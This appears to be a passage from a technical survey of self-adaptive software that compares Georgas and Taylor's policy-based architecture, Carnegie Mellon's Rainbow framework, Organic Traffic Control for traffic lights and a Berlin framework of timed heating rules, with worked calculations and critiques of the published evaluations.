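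Structural constraints can't express everything an operator cares about. For example, they can require a route to the transmitter, but not that an urgent reading be sent within a minute. In 2009, Georgas and Taylor expected to move towards constraints on behaviour.

They also took several years to build the constraint check. The 2004 prototype had only "rudimentary" facilities for it, and constraints were still under development in 2008. The 2009 paper includes the check in the main sequence, but the diagrams of its two test robots show no constraint manager, so the robots provide no evidence of how well the check works.

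Georgas, van der Hoek and Taylor (2005), in *Architectural Runtime Configuration Management in Support of Dependable Self-Adaptive Software*, borrowed an idea from version control to help running programs recover from bad changes. Their configuration graph records the changes policies make to a program's architecture, much as version control records the changes programmers make to shared code. Each point on the graph is an arrangement of the program, and each line between points is a change, labelled with the policy that caused it. They wanted to protect against faulty policies, conflicts between policies, and combinations of policies that leave a system insecure. An architect who finds such a result can return the program to an earlier arrangement.

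Rollback depended on a person noticing the problem, because the 2005 system had no test for a bad arrangement. It also did not disable the policy responsible, so the same policy could repeat the change the next time its observations held. Georgas and Taylor suggested disabling such policies automatically as future work. They left restoring data held inside components to an existing tool.

One undergraduate built the first prototype in eight weeks. In a test with the game KLAX, the system changed the game from matching shapes to matching words and back again. The graph should have contained two arrangements, since the game ended as it began, but it contained three because the prototype could not yet recognise identical arrangements. The prototype also did not yet display the cause of each change, which an architect would need to find the faulty policy.

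### The Robocode robot

Georgas and Taylor tested the approach on two robots. The first, ArchWall, fought in Robocode, a simulator in which programmers' robots battle each other. A robot loses energy when it is hit or collides with something. It also uses energy on each shot, but gets back a multiple of that energy if the shot hits.

ArchWall moved along the walls of the battlefield, kept its gun pointed at the centre and fired at every robot it detected. Against ten of the sample robots that come with the simulator, it tended to finish between fourth and sixth.

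Georgas and Taylor then added four policies. When ArchWall's energy fell below 60, one policy replaced the component that fired at everything with one that fired only at nearby robots, which are easier to hit. Other policies changed how the robot moved and scanned as the number of opponents fell. The adaptive version tended to finish between second and fourth and sometimes won. Georgas and Taylor did not have to modify any of the original components.

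These results are very informal. Georgas and Taylor report where the robot "tends to rank" but don't give the number of battles, the average rank or the variation between runs. The comparison combines two changes, better tactics and the ability to swap components during a battle. A conventional robot with an ordinary instruction to hold its fire at long range when energy is below 60 might have done just as well. Georgas and Taylor mainly wanted to show that the approach was feasible in robotics, and the study supports that. But they describe no battle in which anyone edited a policy while the robot was fighting, although they present the ability to do so as the approach's most important advantage.

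### The Mindstorms robot

The second robot, Archie, had three wheels and was built from a LEGO Mindstorms kit. It drove to a set place in the laboratory, picked up a small ball if it found one, and carried it back to the start. The kit's processor had only 64 kilobytes of working memory, so most of the software ran on a PC that communicated with the robot over Bluetooth.

Archie's first navigation component calculated the robot's position from the rotation of its motors. The Bluetooth connection sometimes lost or corrupted this data, which could make the position badly wrong. The component reported a failure when the data fell outside a reasonable range. A policy then replaced it with a component that used an ultrasonic sensor to follow the walls until a light sensor detected the more reflective floor at the starting point.

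The failure was in communication, not in a sensor. In 2008 Georgas and Taylor mostly blamed heavy traffic that overflowed the communication buffers, and in 2009 they blamed incompatible Bluetooth drivers. The policy worked without identifying the cause, because it depended only on whether navigation had failed. The replacement was cruder, but it kept no running estimate of position that bad data could corrupt. Georgas and Taylor don't report how often Archie got home with or without the policy.

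### The mismatch with ordinary robot software

Both robots took more work than one would expect from the short policies. Programmers usually write robot software as a fixed sequence of instructions. A command to move forward may not return control to the program until the movement is finished, so the robot has arrived before the next instruction runs. Components in Georgas and Taylor's design send each other messages and continue without waiting, and events are not guaranteed to arrive in a particular order. Each component therefore had to keep track of its unfinished exchanges with the others.

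Georgas and Taylor concluded that this effort is not worthwhile unless a robot has a strong need to adapt. The claim that policies are independent of the program is only partly true, because an architect can write a policy separately only if someone has already designed the program's parts to be added and removed safely.

Robot developers have since widely adopted component-based software, especially the framework ROS. In *ROSA*, Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2025) built a rule-based managing system on its successor, ROS 2, and tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. ROSA's rules mark a configuration as unusable when a measurement violates a constraint, for example when the water is too murky for a high-altitude search. A planner, rather than the rules, selects a replacement. Engineers still have to describe the components, alternatives and constraints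 in advance, and the components must still allow the system to start and stop them at runtime.

### How much foresight the approach needs

Georgas and Taylor wrote that the low-battery behaviour could be added to a deployed system "with little foresight on the part of the architect at design-time". Nobody has to think of burst transmission before the node goes into service, but someone must eventually write the policy and supply a working data buffer. The node must also have a battery monitor to provide the observation, and its receiver and transmitter must be separate enough for a buffer to fit between them.

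The approach therefore lets people postpone some decisions until they know more. On Deep Space 1, engineers might have used a policy to put new navigation software into service without replacing most of the old code. They would still have had to work out how to navigate with the remaining instruments and write the software to do it.

General observations help a little with unanticipated situations, because the system can record that a request has gone unanswered even if nobody predicted the cause. But a policy still has to specify what to add or remove in response. Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Adaptive Security*, found that existing adaptive security systems had the same limit and could handle only threats from changes foreseen at design time. They propose adding automated discovery of new threats, with people resolving the uncertain cases.

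### Observations from outside the system

In the 2004 design, observations can also come from other software systems, and a human operator can send instructions in the same form. This helps when a node needs to respond to something its own sensors can't detect. But anyone who can get the system to accept a false observation can also trigger a policy without changing any code.

If the relay node accepted a false LowBattery report, for example, it would start holding back readings, perhaps including an urgent one. The expert system would have applied the policy correctly, and the new arrangement would keep a route to the transmitter, as the constraint requires. The configuration graph would correctly record switch_to_burst as the cause. An architect who traced the change would find a sensible policy and might not suspect the report that triggered it. Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy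 in Check*, argue more generally that adaptation itself becomes a target, since manipulated observations can lead even a rule-based controller to make a valid but harmful change.

A false instruction from a supposed operator could do more lasting damage. If it triggered an AddPolicy or RemovePolicy response, it would change how the system responded to later, genuine observations. The 2004 paper does not explain how the system would verify who sent an instruction. A deployed version would need to authenticate outside sources, record the source of each observation alongside the policy it triggered, and restrict which sources could trigger policy changes.

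## Rainbow: choosing among written repair strategies by expected benefit

Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University, selects one repair strategy at a time. When several apply, it estimates how much each would benefit the system and runs the one with the highest estimate. Like Georgas and Taylor's design, Rainbow keeps an architectural model and readable rules outside the program they change. In Georgas and Taylor's design, however, every policy whose observations hold contributes its responses, so two policies with opposite aims can both act on the same program. The survey *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) calls adaptation based on architectural models an established approach and cites Rainbow's 2004 paper among its sources.

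### From a measurement to a repair

*Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) describes a loop much like MAPE-K. Probes keep the architectural model up to date with measurements such as each client's response time. If a response time exceeds a stated limit, the adaptation engine chooses a strategy and carries it out through effectors, which change the running system. As in Georgas and Taylor's design, structural constraints restrict the changes, for example by requiring every client to connect to exactly one group of servers.

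Rainbow's example strategy for slow responses looks for two causes. If the server group is overloaded, the strategy adds a server. If the client's connection has too little bandwidth, it moves the client to a better group. If it finds neither cause, it returns "false" and changes nothing, so a site slowed by a jammed database would stay slow.

The 2004 version could not resolve conflicts between goals, such as when a repair that speeds up the service pushes its cost over a limit. Garlan and colleagues suggested using a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the system's owners value it, and later versions of Rainbow do this.

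### Operators, tactics and strategies

Engineers write Rainbow's adaptation rules in a language called Stitch. Its smallest unit is the operator, a single command that the managed system offers, such as activating a server.

A tactic combines operators into one step of a repair. It has a condition that must hold first, an action, and an effect that should follow. For example, a tactic for adding a server might require at least one spare and activate it, and its expected effect would be one fewer spare. Each tactic also carries an estimate of its costs and benefits, such as responses 1,000 milliseconds faster for the cost of one more server.

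A strategy is a tree of tactics. Each branch has a condition, a tactic and a waiting time, after which Rainbow checks the updated model and picks the next branch. Engineers also give each branch a likelihood, which Rainbow uses to predict the strategy's outcome before running it.

The standard example is Znn.com, an imitation news site that researchers built for testing adaptive systems. During a surge of visitors, the site can pay for more servers or serve simpler pages. Angelopoulos, Souza and Pimentel, in *Requirements and Architectural Approaches to Adaptive Software Systems*, reproduce one of its Stitch strategies, which applies when too many clients are waiting too long:

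1. Activate one server and wait half a second.
2. If too many clients are still waiting, activate another server and wait two seconds.
3. If that was not enough, lower the quality of the content and wait two more seconds.
4. If the problem persists, return to step 2 a limited number of times, then stop.

The strategy ends early if response times return to normal. Two other strategies remove servers when costs are too high and raise content quality when it is too low, so this rule base can reverse earlier changes, unlike the switch_to_burst policy.

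### How Rainbow scores a strategy

Garlan (2017), in *Self-Adaptive Systems*, sets out the calculation. Rainbow works back from the ends of a strategy's tree to its root:

expected change at a step = the step's own stated effect + the sum, over its branches, of (likelihood × expected change on that branch)

Rainbow adds the result for the whole tree to the system's current condition, converts each quality into a utility between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted sum. In Garlan's example, the predicted utilities are 0.4 for response time, 1 for content quality, 0.2 for cost and 0.6 for disruption. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the strategy scores 0.58.

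Most of the numbers in the following comparison for Znn.com are invented. The exceptions come from *RAIDE*, a 2009 poster by Rainbow's developers, Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl. In the poster, adding a server cuts response time by 1,000 milliseconds, and the utility of a response time is 0.9 at 500 milliseconds, 0.5 at 1,500 and 0 at 4,000. The comparison assumes straight lines between those points.

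Suppose pages take 2,900 milliseconds to arrive, and the site is running two servers at full quality. Two servers have a cost utility of 0.8, and each extra server lowers it by 0.2. Full quality has a utility of 1, and each step down in quality lowers it by 0.4.

The first strategy adds a server, which saves 1,000 milliseconds, with a 40% chance of needing a second that saves the same again. Its expected saving is 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,400 milliseconds, and it adds 1.4 servers on average. The second strategy lowers quality by one step, which saves 1,200 milliseconds, with a 50% chance of needing another step that saves the same again. Its expected saving is 1,800 milliseconds, and it lowers quality by 1.5 steps on average.

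| | Weight | No change | Add servers | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected response time (ms) | | 2,900 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Utility of response time | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Utility of content quality | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Utility of cost | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Score | | 0.570 | 0.654 | 0.610 |

Rainbow would add servers. If the owners swapped the weights for quality and cost, adding servers would score 0.606 and lowering quality 0.650, so Rainbow would lower quality instead. The swap would not change the text of either strategy. Anyone predicting what the system will do therefore has to read the weights, the utilities and the estimated effects as well as the rules.

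The method averages a strategy's possible outcomes before computing utility, which can hide risk. Adding servers leads to 1,900 milliseconds 60% of the time and 900 milliseconds otherwise. The average, 1,500 milliseconds, has a utility of 0.50, but the utilities of the two outcomes average about 0.55. The difference doesn't change the ranking here, but it could matter for a strategy with a small chance of a very bad result.

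Garlan also describes using Rainbow against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with requests. One strategy absorbs the traffic with more servers and simpler pages, another blocks or slows suspected attackers, and a third makes visitors prove that they are human or log in again. The choice depends on whether the owners care more about removing attackers or sparing legitimate users. His group analysed these choices with a model checker, a program that calculates how a system could behave. This lets people inspect the combined effect of rules and weights before a real attack.

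### When a stated effect is wrong or no strategy fits

Suppose Znn.com's database is the real bottleneck, so each extra server saves only 400 milliseconds. If the likelihoods stay the same, adding servers is then worth 0.570, the same as doing nothing, and lowering quality would be better. Rainbow would still predict 0.654 and add servers, because its rule contains a wrong number even though the wording looks sensible.

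The tree limits the damage, because the strategy checks response times after each step and lowers quality if the servers don't help. But the scoring method doesn't correct the estimate of 1,000 milliseconds, so Rainbow would make the same choice in the next surge. Some of the traffic-light controllers in the next section would correct such an estimate from experience.

A strategy can also take the wrong next step if it checks a tactic's effect too soon. The release notes *What's new in Rainbow Yellow (v3.0)*, from Carnegie Mellon's ABLE group, which publishes the software, give the example of a cloud server that takes 30 seconds to start and another 15 to affect response times. A strategy that waited only half a second would detect no improvement and add another server, at extra cost. In version 3.0, a tactic specifies how long its direct effect may take, and the strategy separately specifies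 how long to wait for response times to improve. If the direct effect doesn't appear in time, the tactic counts as failed, and the strategy can include a branch for that case. Version 3.0 also fixed an older fault in which Rainbow could select a branch whose tactic could not run, such as adding a server when none was spare.

If a strategy finishes all its steps without solving the problem, Rainbow scores the strategies again, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues. If none applies, the system stays as it is. Rainbow selects from complete strategies that people have written and does not assemble new ones from the available tactics. Engineers can include a human operator in a strategy, with a longer waiting time and a likelihood of success that reflects the person's training and attention, but they have to foresee when to ask for help. Version 3.0 checks that scripts are well formed and that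 the parts they refer to exist, but its release notes do not mention a search for coverage gaps like ONCOCIN's.

### Evaluation on Znn.com, and a comparison with Zanshin

Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl (2009), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Rainbow self-adaptive system*, tested whether Rainbow could maintain Znn.com's quality as conditions changed, how much computing power it used, and how much work it took to set up. According to a summary hosted by the Hasso Plattner Institute, the researchers compared Rainbow with basic manual configuration, measuring the combined benefit to the site's providers and users. They concluded that Rainbow was more effective and that its overhead was low. They had hypothesized an overhead of 1–2% on crucial resources such as processor time. Basic manual configuration is a weak baseline, however, so the result doesn't show that a site needs Rainbow's scoring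 rather than a short script that adds servers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues later tested the simplest of Rainbow's Znn.com strategies, which only lowers content quality, by translating it into their own system, Zanshin. They used an equivalent load, in which traffic rose from 6 visits a minute to 600 in five minutes, stayed there for 18 minutes and then declined over the next 36. Compared with no adaptation, response time improved by 67.4% and throughput by 8.7%.

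Violations of the site's response-time requirement fell much less, from 518 to 408, or about 21%. The site also failed its requirement for high-quality content 214 times. The strategy made the site much faster overall, but many visitors still waited too long and others received poorer pages. The researchers ran only Zanshin, so these results don't show which system performs better.

The comparison is more useful for showing how the two systems make decisions. Zanshin's rules start from requirements, such as delivering a page within a time limit at least 90% of the time. If several written responses apply, Zanshin uses the one its designers listed first. This is easier to predict than a weighted score, but it fixes the priorities in advance. Rainbow can respond to the same problem differently depending on current costs and response times.

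Zanshin can also adjust settings using only the direction of their effects, for example that adding servers improves performance but raises cost. Designers are less likely to get a direction wrong than an exact figure like 1,000 milliseconds, but they can't tell from a direction alone whether a small gain is worth the added cost. If none of its written responses applies, Zanshin abandons the adaptation. Both systems therefore depend on someone to have supplied a suitable response.

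### The effort of adding Rainbow to a system

According to the 2009 poster, customising Rainbow took about 34 hours for Znn.com and 93 for TalkShoe, a real service that hosted voice talk shows. For TalkShoe, Rainbow monitored the production of show recordings and reported problems to a human operator. Connecting Rainbow to TalkShoe's software took 56 of the 93 hours, and writing the Stitch scripts took 21, compared with 8.5 for Znn.com. A later paper with some of the same authors swaps the two totals, but either way each project took less than two and a half working weeks. Members of the team that created Rainbow did the work, which probably made it faster.

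*Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System* (Cámara, Correia and colleagues, 2015) reports a harder test. Three developers with no experience of Rainbow added it to DCAS, a commercial system that collects data from devices in renewable-energy plants, such as wind towers and solar panels. They first spent 145 hours removing the adaptation already built into DCAS and giving Rainbow access to the program. They then spent 91 hours customising Rainbow, including 35 on the strategies and tactics.

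### Rainbow against built-in adaptation

DCAS collects data through pollers, which are processes that each request data from one device and wait for the answer. A few slow devices can therefore keep many pollers busy. The original software adapted by adding pollers when the queue of requests kept growing and removing them when the queue stayed empty. It also polled slow devices less often.

The developers first wrote Stitch rules that copied this behaviour, then tested both versions with 100 data streams, each polled once a second. After ten minutes they added a two-second delay to a quarter of the streams, and ten minutes later they removed it. In both versions, throughput fell from 200–250 requests a second to below 50 and recovered only when the delay ended.

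The developers then revised the rule for adding pollers, shortening its waiting time and raising its limit from one poller per slow stream to two. With the new rule, the system recovered within 200 seconds, while the devices were still slow. This required more active pollers, which Cámara and colleagues considered acceptable because performance was the system's main priority.

The old limit probably explains much of the original failure. Twenty-five slow streams, each polled once a second and occupying a poller for two seconds per poll, would keep about 50 pollers busy, but the rule no longer applied once there were more than 25 pollers. This left a coverage gap in which performance was still poor but the strategy for improving it was unavailable. People, not Rainbow, discovered the gap and repaired it by changing the rule.

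The experiment therefore shows that the rules were easy to improve, but gives little evidence about choosing strategies by expected utility. The developers did not make the same changes to the built-in version, which might also have recovered. They report that revising the Stitch rules took minutes and required only a restart, while tuning the built-in version for a new site typically took two working days, and changes required recompiling and redeploying the software. These are different tasks, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the code also suggests that the Stitch rules were easier to change, since they were in one place while the built-in adaptation logic was spread over eight classes.

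Rainbow also made it practical to automate starting another processing node when new devices exceeded the capacity of the existing nodes, which operators had done by hand. The automation work took 57 hours, about a quarter of the time for the initial conversion. In a test that added 50 streams to a running system, Rainbow assigned them to a second node and started it. It could not move some of the existing devices to a less busy node, and a new rule could not have changed this, because engineers had to fix the arrangement of probes and effectors during development.

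### Corrupted measurements

Rainbow bases every decision on its model, which relies on data from probes. In *Robustness Evaluation of the Rainbow Framework for Self-Adaptation*, Cámara, de Lemos and colleagues tested how Rainbow responds when that data is bad. They sent empty messages, removed timestamps, swapped the names of measurements and replaced values with impossible numbers. They ran separate tests for when Rainbow was analysing a problem, choosing a strategy and carrying it out.

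| | Znn.com | DCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 209 | 295 |
| Tests that exposed a problem | 108 (52%) | 160 (54%) |
| Share of failures that were silent | 97.3% | 94.7% |

Rainbow never crashed completely or needed a restart. A few tests caused an internal error, always when a probe written in Java sent a null message. In all the other failures, Rainbow kept running without reporting a problem. Sometimes it ignored the bad message and kept an old value in the model, and sometimes it accepted a clearly false value, such as a negative response time.

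A negative response time would satisfy any upper limit, so Rainbow would not start a repair even while visitors waited. If the false value arrived during a repair, the strategy could end early because the problem appeared solved. The strategies, weights and stated effects could all be correct, so an engineer who inspected them would find nothing wrong.

Cámara and colleagues found similar failures in the two systems, even though separate teams had customised Rainbow for them. They concluded that customisation has little effect on the controller's robustness, and attributed this to the model manager, which stands between the probes and the components that make decisions. But the false values also entered through the model manager. A check that rejects impossible values and reports missing ones would raise alarms for many of these silent failures. The study did not measure how much the failures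 harmed the managed systems.

### Fast rules and slower optimisation

Rainbow compares only the strategies that people have written, so it may miss a better combination of changes that an optimiser could find by searching all the permitted ones. *Incremental Self-Adaptation of Dynamic Architectures Attaining Optimality and Scalability* (Ghahremani, 2023) examines the trade-off between fixed rules and exhaustive search. Fixed rules are quick to run, readable and individually easy to check early, but they depend on assumptions made at design time and usually produce less than the best result. Exhaustive search can guarantee quality but becomes slow as systems grow.

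A better plan can produce less total benefit if it takes longer to compute. In an invented example, a failure reduces a system's benefit by one unit per second. A rule cuts that loss by 90% immediately, while an optimiser eliminates it after ten seconds of planning. The rule does better if the next failure comes within 100 seconds, and the optimiser does better if it comes later. After one minute, the rule has lost 6 units and the optimiser 10. After five minutes, the rule has lost 30 and the optimiser 10.

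Ghahremani compared fixed rules and an optimiser with a combined method called Venus, using Znn.com and a simulated online marketplace. In the marketplace, the fixed rules lost benefit because they sometimes chose the wrong repair or made repairs in the wrong order. The optimiser lost benefit because it took longer to plan, including in tests where failures arrived close together.

Venus writes its rules as patterns that match parts of the architecture, such as a failed component, and attaches a utility to each part. It can then calculate how much one repair would change the total utility without evaluating the whole system again. Venus needs accurate utilities, but Ghahremani considers these hard to specify for complex systems, and so also trains models to predict how much a repair will change utility. A second method, HypeZon, switches between existing rule-based and optimising planners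 while the system runs.

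## Traffic lights and heating: new rules tried in simulation before use

Rainbow repeats a wrong estimate until an engineer corrects it, and it cannot add a strategy that its engineers left out. Organic Traffic Control, a German system for controlling traffic lights, revises its estimates as it measures delays and also adds new rules. A framework from the Technical University of Berlin does something similar for heating and other systems. When no existing rule fits, both search for a new rule in a model before using that rule in the real system.

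### A junction with three layers

A signal plan divides a junction's traffic into phases, which are groups of movements that get a green light together. The plan sets the length of each phase, and the cycle time is the length of one full round of phases. At many junctions, engineers prepare a few plans from past traffic counts and switch between them by time of day.

*Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) describes a drop in traffic that such a timetable would miss. On the afternoon of Sunday 27 June 2010, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell sharply because Germany was playing England in the World Cup in South Africa. Fixed plans also get worse over the years as traffic changes, so engineers have to keep reviewing them.

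Prothmann's design keeps the ordinary signal controller as the managed system and adds a managing system with two layers. The lower layer is a rule base that matches the current traffic to a signal plan. The upper layer evolves new plans in a traffic simulator when the rule base has no suitable plan.

### How the rules choose a plan

The rule base is a learning classifier system, which scores its rules according to experience. Its rules are called classifiers. Prothmann adapted a widely used version called XCS, which Wilson introduced in 1995. Each classifier has these main parts:

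- The condition gives a range of traffic flow, in vehicles per hour, for each signal group (a set of lights that always show the same colour). The rule matches when every measured flow is within its range.
- The action is a signal plan.
- The prediction is the average delay per vehicle to expect under that plan.
- The fitness measures how accurate the prediction has been, compared with other rules that recommend the same plan in similar traffic.

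A rule that correctly predicts a long delay can therefore have high fitness. This is useful because the system must reliably identify bad plans as well as good ones.

Several matching rules may recommend the same plan. The system combines their predictions (p), giving more weight to rules with higher fitness (F):

predicted delay for a plan = sum(p × F) / sum(F)

Suppose three rules match the current traffic, with these invented values:

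| Rule | Plan | Prediction p (seconds) | Fitness F | p × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 18 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | A | 30 | 0.6 | 18.0 |
| 3 | B | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

The prediction for plan A is 21.6 / 0.8 = 27 seconds, and for plan B it is 12.5 / 0.5 = 25 seconds, so the junction uses plan B. With a plain average, the prediction for plan A would have been 24 seconds and the junction would have chosen it, mostly because of rule 1, whose predictions have been unreliable.

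With the settings Prothmann recommends, a plan runs for at least two cycles before the system evaluates it. Each rule that recommended the plan then moves its prediction one-fifth of the way towards the measured delay. If plan B causes delays of 30 seconds, rule 3's prediction rises from 25 to 26, then to 26.8 and 27.4. Plan A now has the lower predicted delay, so the junction switches to it. With a 90-second cycle, these three updates take nine minutes.

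Only one rule recommends plan B, so that rule's fitness cancels out of the formula, and the result would be 25 seconds even if the fitness were 0.01. Low fitness reduces a rule's influence only when another rule recommends the same plan.

### When no rule matches

When no rule matches the current situation, standard XCS creates one with a random action and tries it out. Prothmann rejected this for traffic lights because most random plans would greatly increase delays. Learning would also be slow, since there are thousands of possible plans and each trial takes at least one cycle. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, likewise found that the number of trials such systems need depends largely on the task's complexity.

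Organic Traffic Control instead responds on two timescales. Sommer's *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system* describes how the rule layer immediately applies the best plan available while the upper layer searches for a better one.

Suppose a concert ends and 900 vehicles an hour arrive on a road where no rule covers more than 700. The junction immediately takes these steps:

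1. It compares the measured flows with the flows for which the simulator originally bred each stored plan, and finds the closest match.
2. It copies that rule and widens the copy's ranges just enough to include the new traffic.
3. It checks that the plan's green times can carry the measured flow in every signal group. If they can't, it discards the copy and tries the next closest rule.
4. If no stored plan passes, it uses a default plan as its fallback.

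Meanwhile, the upper layer runs an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a set of candidate plans by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best:

1. It sets the simulator to the measured flows and starts with eight candidate plans.
2. It creates 24 more by mixing and slightly altering existing ones, then simulates 45 minutes of traffic under each.
3. It keeps the best eight of the 32 and repeats the process. In the main tests, it stopped after 12 rounds.
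4. It simulates the last round for three hours per plan to get a more reliable estimate of the delay.
5. It turns the best plan into a rule whose condition covers the measured flows, plus or minus 60 vehicles per hour per lane. The simulated delay becomes the rule's first prediction.

The search takes a few minutes. It tests every candidate plan on the same simulated sequence of arriving vehicles, so no plan scores better just because its traffic was easier. Prothmann also tried changing the sequence during the search, but this did not improve the results.

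A new plan must beat the other candidates in the simulator before it can control real lights. Eurisko could safely test H12' in use, but a bad signal plan would hold up drivers.

### Limits that no search can cross

A traffic engineer, not the simulator, sets the limits that help prevent collisions: minimum green times, the clearing times between conflicting movements and the permitted changes between phases. The signal controller's built-in safety mechanisms also stay active whatever plan it receives.

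The search can't produce a plan that breaks the limits on timing, because it stores each plan as a cycle length and a weight for each phase. Suppose the cycle is 90 seconds, changes between phases take 15 seconds, and each of three phases must last at least 10 seconds. This leaves 45 seconds to distribute. Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 divide them into 10, 20 and 15 seconds, so the phases last 20, 30 and 25 seconds. Any other weights would also produce a plan that respects the minimums, a guarantee that Lenat's slots didn't provide.

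### The Hamburg results

Prothmann tested the system only in simulation, on models of two junctions in Hamburg, one with three arms and one with four. The simulated traffic followed counts from a regular workday, 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. The baseline was the city's own signal plans, one for the morning and one for the afternoon. The real four-arm junction adjusts a few of its green times to traffic, but the simulated baseline kept them fixed at their maximum, which Prothmann expected to make little difference.

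Each test ran for three simulated days, starting with an empty rule base, and Prothmann averaged the results of ten repetitions. The upper layer tested plans in the simulator in one version and used Webster's formula in the other. The formula is a standard way to estimate delay from traffic flows and green times, and it is much faster to compute than running the simulator.

| Junction | Plans tested with | Delay reduction, day 1 | Delay reduction, day 3 | Searches, day 1 | Searches, day 3 |
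|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | Formula | 13.7% | 14.9% | 85 | 38 |
| Three-way | Simulator | 15.4% | 16.6% | 131 | 29 |
| Four-way | Formula | 20.9% | 21.2% | 99 | 59 |
| Four-way | Simulator | 20.8% | 23.2% | 145 | 33 |

Most of the benefit appeared on the first day, while the system was still building its rule base. The stored rules then saved a lot of computation but reduced delays only slightly further. The system still had to run searches, because traffic varied randomly and kept producing combinations that no rule covered.

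The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning. Engineers could have used the same traffic counts and the same search to prepare new fixed plans, which might have achieved much of the reduction. Starting with no rules made the test demanding in one respect, but the traffic was that of an ordinary workday, without a football match or a blocked road, the kinds of events that Prothmann used to justify the design.

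At the four-way junction, the system did slightly worse than the city's plans at the start of the morning rush. It estimated traffic from the last ten signal cycles, so when traffic increased rapidly, its estimates were too low and the rules chose plans suited to lighter traffic.

Sommer suggested giving the upper layer a forecast so that it could begin its search before the traffic changed. In *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control*, Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner tested a neural network that predicted flows at a Hamburg junction five minutes ahead. From Monday to Thursday, its typical error was about 49 vehicles an hour on flows of up to 1,050. They tested it separately from the signal controller, so the results don't show whether better forecasts would reduce delays.

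Prothmann also argues that human-readable rules guarantee transparent behaviour. A single rule is easy to read because it pairs traffic flows with a signal plan. However, in the simulator version, the four-way junction had 400 rules by the third day, each with ten flow ranges. Anyone predicting the junction's next choice would also need the current predictions and fitness values, which change as it operates. The rules are more useful for tracing a past decision, if someone has saved the values from that moment.

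### Rules that state what should happen next

Klös, Göthel and Glesner (2018), in *Comprehensible and dependable self-learning self-adaptive systems*, extend the MAPE-K loop to handle adaptations that don't have the intended effect. Each timed adaptation rule in their framework has a condition, an action and an effect expected within a set time.

In a hypothetical example, a heating rule applies when a room is more than 2 °C below its target. The rule makes the radiator water 10 °C hotter, and the room should then warm by at least 1 °C within 30 minutes. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the rule failed, even if the cause is unknown.

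Rainbow's tactics can have deadlines too, but a missed deadline affects only the next step of the current strategy, whereas repeated failures in the Berlin framework change the rule itself. Klös explains the process in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). The system records each use of a rule, the conditions at the time and whether the expected effect occurred. It then identifies inaccurate rules and classifies their results by how far they differed from the expected effect.

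Suppose the heating system has used its rule 40 times, with these invented results:

| Outside temperature | Uses | Room warmed by 1 °C in time | Average warming in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 °C | 30 | 28 | 1.2 °C |
| 0 °C or below | 10 | 1 | 0.4 °C |

The rule succeeded 29 times out of 40, or about 73% of the time. It was reliable in mild weather but almost useless in frost. The framework would replace it with two narrower rules. The one for mild weather would keep the original prediction, and the one for frost would predict a rise of only 0.4 °C. The system could then tell in advance that hotter water alone would not warm the room quickly enough on a freezing morning.

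Organic Traffic Control has no equivalent step. If a traffic rule is accurate in only half of its range, its average error rises and its fitness falls, but its condition stays the same. The system changes a condition only when it widens a copy of a rule to cover a gap. The heating rules therefore keep more of what the system has learned in readable form. An engineer can see that the rule fails in frost, whereas a low fitness value would show only that it is unreliable.

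The narrower rules can still rest on a wrong explanation. If people open the windows more often on certain days and the system has no window sensor, it may attribute the heat loss to another condition that it does record. A rule can also get credit for warming it didn't cause. On a sunny morning, the room might have warmed by 1 °C without any change to the heating, but the log would still show a success. H59 similarly got credit for other rules' discoveries, but here the error arises because nobody records what would have happened without the rule.

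### Learning and checking a heating rule

When no rule covers a situation, the framework searches for one using run-time models, which are executable models of the system and its surroundings. It updates these models with data collected during operation. A heating model, for example, might calculate how quickly a room warms at different outside and water temperatures. The framework tries possible actions in the model, scores the results with a fitness function that the designers supply, and turns a good solution into a new timed rule.

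A new rule then goes through a separate verification phase, which Klös and colleagues base on formal models that people can understand. These models are timed automata, diagrams of a system's possible states with clocks that limit when it can move between them. Verification can cover combinations of events that a few simulated days might miss. A later section describes similar proofs about rule lists.

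Klös's doctoral thesis, *Safe, intelligent and explainable self-adaptive systems* (2021), develops and implements the full framework, and evaluates its applicability and performance on a smart temperature control system, a drone delivery system and a self-organising factory. These studies show that the approach can be applied to heating and isn't limited to one kind of machine. Testing whether learned rules heat a building better than rules tuned by an experienced engineer would still require a direct comparison in the same building.

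The framework also records its decisions. For each adaptation, it stores the goal the system was failing to meet, the conditions at the time, the chosen rule, and the expected and actual effects. For each learned rule, it stores whether the rule came from observation or simulation and what it replaced. Klös considers these records clear enough for engineers who specialise in adaptive software, but thinks other users may need explanations in ordinary language. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews research on systems that explain themselves and proposes a common definition.

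### When the simulator or model is wrong

One objection to both designs is that an inaccurate model can lead to a bad rule being approved. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks one lane of a two-lane road. Each lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour when its light is green, and the current plan gives the road 30 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle. The simulator, which assumes both lanes are open, calculates a capacity of 2 × 1,800 × 30/70, or about 1,540 vehicles an hour. The real capacity is half that, about 770. If 1,000 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue grows by about 230 vehicles an hour, though the simulator predicts no problem.

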